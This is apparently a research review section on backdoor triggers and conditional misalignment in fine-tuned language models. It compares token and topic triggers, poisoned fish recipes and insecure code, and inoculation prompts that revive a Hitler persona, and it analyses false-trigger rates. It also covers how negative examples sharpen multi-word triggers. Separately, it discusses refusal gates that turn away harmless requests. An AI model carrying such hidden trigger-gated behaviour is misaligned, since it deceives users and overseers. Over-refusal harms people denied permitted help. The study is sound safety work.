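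Das and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with both kinds of trigger. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. With a topic trigger, any prompt about the subject should produce the negative tone, while a token trigger also required the prompt to contain certain ordinary words. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective at inducing negative bias, which at first sight contradicts the argument that a rare token makes a cleaner trigger than a topic.

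The table averages their scores over the three subjects, from 0 for no negativity to 1 for the most. The original model scored 0.13.

| Method | Trigger | Half of the data benign | No benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (several words together) | Token | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX (adjusted embeddings) | Token | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| VPI (answers written by GPT-4) | Topic | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.14 | 0.42 |
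| Preference training | Topic | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Much of the topic advantage comes from VPI, which uses training answers written by a stronger model. Across all the mixtures Das and colleagues tried, plain fine-tuning on a topic averaged 0.21, the same as CBA and slightly below EmbedX.

A bigger problem is that the behaviour is about the trigger topic. A model that becomes more negative about OpenAI in general will show it only when OpenAI comes up, so it needs no gate. The token-triggered model has a harder task, because it must criticise OpenAI when certain words are present and stay neutral about it otherwise. Das and colleagues scored all the models on prompts about the subject and report no false positive rate, so we can't tell from their scores whether any of the models had learned a narrow gate. A fairer comparison would use a behaviour that could appear anywhere, such as answering in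 French.

When benign data made up half of the training set, the score for plain fine-tuning on a topic fell from 0.42 to 0.14, barely above the original model. Among the token triggers, CBA's score fell only from 0.33 to 0.22, and EmbedX's stayed at 0.22. We would expect this if benign data weaken a topic gate more than a token gate. But the score for preference training on a topic fell by no more than CBA's, and VPI's hardly fell, so the training method and the quality of the answers may matter more. The number of triggered examples may also have changed with the mixture.

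None of these studies tests a token gate and a topic gate with the same neutral behaviour while varying the amount and kind of contrast data for both. The claim that topics need more contrast data therefore depends on comparisons across different models, behaviours and tests.

### How far to trust the misalignment rates

Most of the rates for emergent misalignment come from a similar procedure, in which a language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that these rates depend on the few questions asked, the model that does the scoring and the thresholds. The rates can also reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

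The misalignment rate counts only answers that score below a threshold, so it can miss a gate's interference with clean inputs. If fine-tuning lowers the typical alignment score on those inputs from 90 to 40, the rate may still be zero. A rate of zero in 400 answers is also weaker evidence than it looks when the answers are 50 attempts at each of eight questions. Domingues and colleagues propose a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and they compare most of their harmful training sets with benign ones built on the same prompts. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so two gates with equal rates may differ in how much of each kind of misbehaviour they let through.

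The automatic scoring is noisy. When Li and colleagues compared it with human scoring on 200 answers, the rank correlation was about 0.6. That is good enough to detect a broad trend with distance, but scoring noise could easily produce a difference of one or two percentage points between mixtures.

A fair comparison of contrast data has to match the examples' length and format as well as their number. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted another round of harmful training. They later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. Length also matters because forty long answers contain far more tokens to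 learn from than forty short ones.

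## How often do gates fire when they should not?

A gate's false positive rate is an average over clean inputs, most of which look nothing like the trigger. Let $q$ be the share of clean inputs that are near misses, $F_{\text{near}}$ the rate at which the gate opens on them, and $F_{\text{far}}$ the rate at which it opens on all other clean inputs. Then

$$F = q\,F_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,F_{\text{far}}.$$

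Suppose the string model and the fish model both misfire on half of their near misses and never on anything else. If one input in 10,000 is a near miss for "abc123", the string model has a false positive rate of 0.005%. If one input in 50 is a near miss for fish, the fish model's rate is 1%, 200 times as high. A token gate can therefore misfire less often overall even if it handles near misses no better than a topic gate.

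### Is a question about the sea a false positive?

For the fish-recipe experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a language model list 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. In each training set, 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these mixtures. They then asked the models generic and sea-themed versions of the eight standard misalignment questions, none of which is a request for a recipe.

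The paper highlights three of the eight pairs for GPT-4o, trained with 20% poisonous recipes.

| Question | Sea-themed version adds | Misaligned, generic | Misaligned, sea-themed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | In the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Dinner party with historical figures | Seafood | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored | On a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

With 100 answers per question, these rates amount to roughly four, one and nine answers. If both versions had the same rate, a difference of nine answers against none would occur by chance about once in 300 comparisons, and four against none about once in eight. One against none is no evidence of a difference. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single pair, because the sea-themed versions had a higher average rate in both models and at every share of poisonous recipes.

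The generic questions sometimes drew misaligned answers too. The paper's main text reports none at any share, but its appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even at 10%. GPT-4o came closer to a clean gate. At 20%, it also matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so this test detected no interference from the training.

Whether the sea-themed answers are false positives depends on the intended trigger. If the trigger is a request for a fish recipe, all eight sea-themed questions are clean inputs, and the gate misfires on up to 8.7% of the answers to the three highlighted ones. If the trigger is anything related to fish or the sea, the same questions should fire the gate, and 8.7% is a very low hit rate.

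The training data can't settle this, because they contain no harmless answer about fish and no question about boats, and so fit both readings. When the researchers generated the list of other dishes for the contrast data, they excluded anything made with seaweed and anything that traditionally contains fish sauce or anchovy paste. These dishes would have been the most informative near misses, because they involve the sea, as the poisoned recipes do, but don't have fish as a main ingredient. It is reasonable to say that the model learned a broad gate because nothing in its training favoured a narrow one. Users who ask about fishing trips get the misaligned answers under either reading.

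The rates also understate how far the gate opens. A misaligned answer requires an open gate and a model that misbehaves on that occasion, so

$$\text{observed rate} = g \times m,$$

where $g$ is how far the gate opens and $m$ is the rate of misaligned answers when it is fully open. If $m$ is 9%, the gate is almost fully open on the fishing trip. If $m$ is 45%, it is about one-fifth open. The experiment doesn't tell us which, because it has no input on which we know the gate to be fully open. Asking the model for recipes for seaweed soup, fish-sauce noodles and chicken, and counting the poisoned ones, would give a much clearer picture of the boundary.

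Gates on code were also broad. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and chat. Misalignment rose when a question came inside a web-application template or a fill-in-the-blank line of Python. It rose less when the prompt only mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer. That mention looks nothing like the format of the training data, so the gate seems to respond to the subject of programming as well as to the format of code.

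Some cues are much harder to guess, and few testers would think to try them. For example, a DeepSeek model trained on bad security advice mixed with harmless chat gave misaligned answers when asked to explain things as if to a complete beginner. That phrase presumably fits the kind of person who asked for advice in the training data.

### Prompts that resemble an inoculation prompt

Inoculation prompting is a technique for training on flawed data without making a model worse in general. During training, developers add a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the prompt. Developers then leave the prompt out when they use the model.

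The technique deliberately turns the system prompt into a trigger. It works as intended if the gate stays shut under every other system prompt, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. These were false positives, because neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did this.

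A second experiment mixed a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography into many ordinary examples. The questions for these answers all included the same unusual formatting instruction. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the prompt contained that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of them, at least when there was no system prompt. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

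The rate was also substantial under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the inoculation prompt but has the opposite meaning. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. The "be funny" result is weaker evidence of a misfiring gate than it seems, because that prompt makes the persona more likely by itself. It raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without an inoculation prompt.

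A different inoculation prompt, which asked for the kind of answer a famous person from the twentieth century might give, produced a much narrower gate. The models claimed to be Hitler in 90% of answers under the exact prompt, but never without a system prompt or when the prompt lacked just the words for "well-known" or "twentieth-century". Some paraphrases that kept the whole meaning did bring the persona back. This gate followed the meaning of its trigger more closely than the one that opened on an opposite instruction, although both came from the same harmful examples.

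The difference may come from how specific the two prompts are. "Twentieth-century" and "well-known" both narrow down whose answer to give, so a model that has combined them can detect when one is missing. "Unexpected" rules out very little. This is a guess, since there are only two prompts to compare, and Dubiński and colleagues treat the results as illustrations of what can happen.

The source of the training answers also matters. In a third experiment, models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's answers, the exact prompt later produced 21.6% misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it was trained on its own answers, the exact prompt produced 11.6%, and two similar prompts, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning, produced no misaligned answers.

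The linear theory can explain this, because the size of a training step depends on the error, and a model makes only a small error on answers it was already likely to give under the same prompt. In other models, Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the original model. But training on a model's own answers also cut the hit rate by nearly half, so it may have produced a weaker gate rather than a more precise one. If the similar prompts had always opened the gate a tenth as far as the exact one, their rate would have dropped from about 2% to 1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only a few hundred answers.

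### Can overlap predict where a gate misfires?

If the linear theory is a good guide, the overlap between an input's hidden vector and those of the training prompts should predict a gate's misfires. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 32-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code.

They first found the $k$ main directions along which the training prompts' hidden vectors varied in the original model. For each test prompt with hidden vector $a$, they then calculated

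$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|P(a-\mu)|}{|a-\mu|},$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of the training prompts and $P$ keeps only the part along those $k$ directions. An overlap of 1 means that the test prompt differs from the average training prompt only in ways that training prompts also differ from one another.

Next, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted each prompt's vector. They reconstructed each test prompt's shift from the average shift and the main directions of shift among the training prompts, then took the cosine between the reconstructed and real shifts. With 128 directions and the vector at the prompt's last token, the average cosine was about 0.7 to 0.9. The test prompts were general user questions or harmful requests, not examples of the training task. Fine-tuning therefore moved the vectors of very different prompts in much the same way as those of the training prompts,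 which looks more like a general change in the model than a gate.

The cosine still varied from prompt to prompt, and prompts with more overlap had more similar shifts. At layer 32 of 64, a curve based on overlap accounted for 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when the researchers replaced the training directions with random vectors. At the last layer, overlap accounted for only 26%. When the researchers averaged the vectors over the whole prompt, it accounted for no more than 25% at either layer.

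This supports the theory in the middle layers of the network, but it doesn't yet show that overlap predicts misbehaviour. A shift in a hidden vector can be harmless, and overlap predicted the shift poorly in the last layer, which is closest to the output.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to predicting behaviour in a separate analysis. Using only the hidden vectors that prompts had before the harmful training, a linear model accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards. But the linear model was fitted to scores from other test questions, and its inputs did not measure closeness to the training data. It may have learned which questions tend to get harmful answers from almost any model. As some evidence of this, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores correlated with those of the pre-trained model, which was not trained on the harmful examples.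 The average correlation was only about 0.30, however, or 9% of the variation.

Overlap is probably most useful for ranking inputs by risk, much like the distances that Li and colleagues measured between prompts and training data. Converting ranks into false positive rates would require testing the model on inputs at several levels of overlap.

Low alignment scores can also have causes other than a gate. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Ordinary answers from a narrow field can apparently disturb a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, and without a benign comparison model, researchers would count this as misfiring.

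### Flipped labels in one part of a gene

Koilakos and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the linear theory, because they kept the hidden vectors fixed and trained only a linear classifier. The classifier predicted whether changing a single letter of the BRCA1 gene damages the gene's function. The data covered 3,644 changes, including 1,736 in the part of the gene that encodes the protein's BRCT region and 795 in the part that encodes its RING region.

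The researchers swapped the labels "damaging" and "harmless" for changes in one region. In effect, this trains a conditional behaviour triggered by the region. They evaluated the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen damaging change a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

| Labels flipped | AUROC in BRCT | AUROC in RING |
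|---|---|---|
| None | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| All in BRCT | 0.415 | 0.791 |
| All in RING | 0.789 | 0.649 |

Most of the effect was in the targeted region, but each flip also lowered the other region's score by about 0.06. Flipping RING caused this drop with fewer than half as many false labels. Koilakos and colleagues attribute the spillover to partial overlap between the two regions' hidden vectors.

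The gate was also far from complete. A classifier that had learned the exact opposite ranking in BRCT would have had an AUROC of $1 - 0.849 = 0.151$ there, not 0.415. A linear classifier can't reverse the ranking just by detecting the region, because a feature for "this is in BRCT" adds the same amount to every score in BRCT and leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. To reverse the order in one region only, the classifier needs features that indicate damage in that region and not elsewhere. The result falls between two extremes. If damage had the same direction everywhere, no linear classifier could reverse the order in one region and preserve it in the other, whereas with orthogonal directions a classifier could do both perfectly.

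The experiment is therefore better evidence about overlap between the behaviours than about how well the model's vectors separate the regions. A deeper network might produce a cleaner gate from the same vectors because it could multiply the two signals.

Correctly labelled data also interfered with the gate. When 60% of the BRCT labels were false, a classifier trained on BRCT alone should have learned the reversed ranking. The actual classifier, trained on the whole gene, still scored 0.732 in BRCT, and 0.576 when 80% were false. The correct labels from the rest of the gene evidently preserved the ordinary ranking, as we would expect if many signs of damage are common to all regions.

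### When part of a token trigger is enough

For a trigger made of several words, the obvious near miss is a text that contains only some of them. The false-trigger rate is the share of such texts that open the gate, which is $F_{\text{near}}$ in the formula at the start for this kind of trigger. Negative examples are contrast data designed to reduce this rate.

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes SOS, a method of this type for text classifiers. The gate should open only if all $n$ trigger words are present, so the negative examples are ordinary texts with $n-1$ of the words inserted and the correct label kept. Training changes the embeddings of the trigger words, much as in the single-row gates that Yang and colleagues built.

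*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that the negative examples must include texts from every class. Suppose a three-word trigger should make the classifier label any film review negative. If the researchers inserted the partial trigger only into positive reviews, the classifier could learn a new gate that labels reviews positive when they contain two of the three words.

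A small calculation shows why a gate opens on fragments without such examples. Let the score be 2 when the gate should open and $-2$ when it should stay shut, with each of three words adding an equal amount. If training has only texts with all three words or none, each word needs to add $4/3$. Any two words then give

$$-2 + 2\times\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.67,$$

and the gate opens. With negative examples, removing a single word must lower the score from 2 to $-2$, so each word has to add 4, and the offset falls from $-2$ to $-10$. In general, each of $n$ words needs $n$ times as much weight. Precision about fragments has a price for token gates too, and the price rises with the length of the trigger.

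Bullwinkel and colleagues studied models trained on prompts with the complete DEPLOYMENT trigger and prompts without it. To test fragments, they drew 100 random sets of each size from the trigger's five tokens. If the five tokens have equal weight, the calculation gives a score of $-0.4$ with two tokens and $0.4$ with three, so the gate should start to open at three. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models did respond strongly to fragments of about three or more tokens.

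Results for other models did not fit equal weighting of the trigger's tokens. Models based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments. In the smallest model, much of the strong response to single tokens could come from the vertical bar, because if the two bars are separate tokens, a token chosen at random from the trigger is a bar 40% of the time. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, so a gate trained on a fixed string can still respond partly to meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between these responses and model size or fine-tuning method.

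*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports false positive rates for triggers of one to five words. A trigger counts as present only if the query contains all its words, in any position. The table shows the share of 5,000 general queries that wrongly set off the behaviour.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
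| Mistral, 12 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A rate of 1% is about 50 queries. The single-word triggers include the name of a dementia drug and an abbreviation from machine learning, which hardly any general query would contain. So the gates were probably opening on queries that lacked the word but resembled the training examples in some other way.

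Adding a second word helped less than we might expect. If a gate detected each word separately, with independent error rates of 1%, it would fire wrongly on only 0.01% of queries. The measured rates are 20 to 30 times higher than this calculation gives for each model. The errors must therefore tend to occur together, for instance on queries that resemble the triggered ones in style or subject.

We can't determine the false-trigger rate from the table. Suppose one general query in 1,000 contains exactly one word of a two-word trigger, and the gate opens on all of them. This would add only 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate, even though the gate hadn't learned to require both words. Koilakos and colleagues avoided this problem by testing near matches of their DNA motifs separately.

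### Refusing harmless requests

Most people who use an AI assistant have encountered a gate that responds to meaning, because developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests. This gate triggers a refusal, so a false positive is a refusal of a harmless request. A question about how to kill a frozen program is a typical example of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

As noted earlier, linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. If such prompts make up 1% of an assistant's traffic, a gate that refuses 35% of them adds only 0.35 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. But a nurse who asks about overdoses all day would have about 35% of those questions refused.

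Contrast examples should help, but one-sided examples can move the errors instead of removing them. For example, a simple gate might have two features, one for a violent verb and one for a person as the object. If it is trained from zero weights to output 1 for "How do I kill my neighbour?" and 0 for an unrelated question, both features end up with a weight of 0.5.

| Question | Violent verb | Person | Score before contrast | Score after one contrast example |
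|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| How do I thank my neighbour? | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without contrast examples, both harmless questions score 0.5. Adding the question about the frozen program with a target of 0 shifts all the weight to the other feature. That question then scores 0, but the question about thanking a neighbour scores 1, as high as the harmful request. With contrast examples for each feature, the gate can learn to require both. Weights of 1 and an offset of $-1.5$ give the harmful request a score of 0.5 and both harmless questions a score of $-0.5$.

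A real assistant is trained on so many friendly questions about neighbours that it would not make this particular mistake. The risk is greater in specialised fields, where ordinary training data cover fewer near misses. Zhang and colleagues suspect that even narrow fine-tuning on safe answers could weaken safety elsewhere if it teaches refusal patterns that apply only within one field, but they have not tested this.

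### Which rates can we compare?

None of these experiments tested a token gate and a topic gate under equal conditions. The fish models gave misaligned answers only some of the time, whereas the DEPLOYMENT models learned to print one fixed sentence, so we can't tell from 8.7% and 50% which gate was more open. The prompts also differ in how closely they resemble the trigger, and we have no common scale for comparing a fishing trip with a vertical bar.

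Comparisons within one experiment are safer. Figures in the table are directly comparable only if they have the same letter, and those marked with a dash are not comparable with any other. In groups A and C, which include both kinds of clean input, the gate misfired more on near misses than on unrelated inputs, whether the trigger was a topic or a fixed sequence. In the fish row, a request for a fish recipe is treated as the intended trigger.

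| Trigger | Clean inputs tested | Firing rate | Comparable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: fish dishes (GPT-4o, 20% poisonous) | Three generic questions | 0% | A |
| Topic: fish dishes (GPT-4o, 20% poisonous) | The same three, sea-themed | 1.4% to 8.7% | A |
| Topic: fruit | Harmless prompts | 1% | – |
| Type of request: harmful (linear probes) | Benign prompts that sound harmful | 29% to 42% | – |
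| Instruction: adopt an unexpected character | Instruction to be funny | 0% to 90%, depending on the training run | – |
| One word | General queries | 0.8% to 1.2% | B |
| Two words together | General queries | 0.2% to 0.3% | B |
| Four or five words together | General queries | 0.1% | B |
| Fixed string: DEPLOYMENT, smallest model | One of its five tokens | About 50% | – |
| Fixed DNA motif: CTCF, all sites altered | DNA from elsewhere | 0% | C |
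| Fixed DNA motif: CTCF, all sites altered | Natural near matches | 32% | C |
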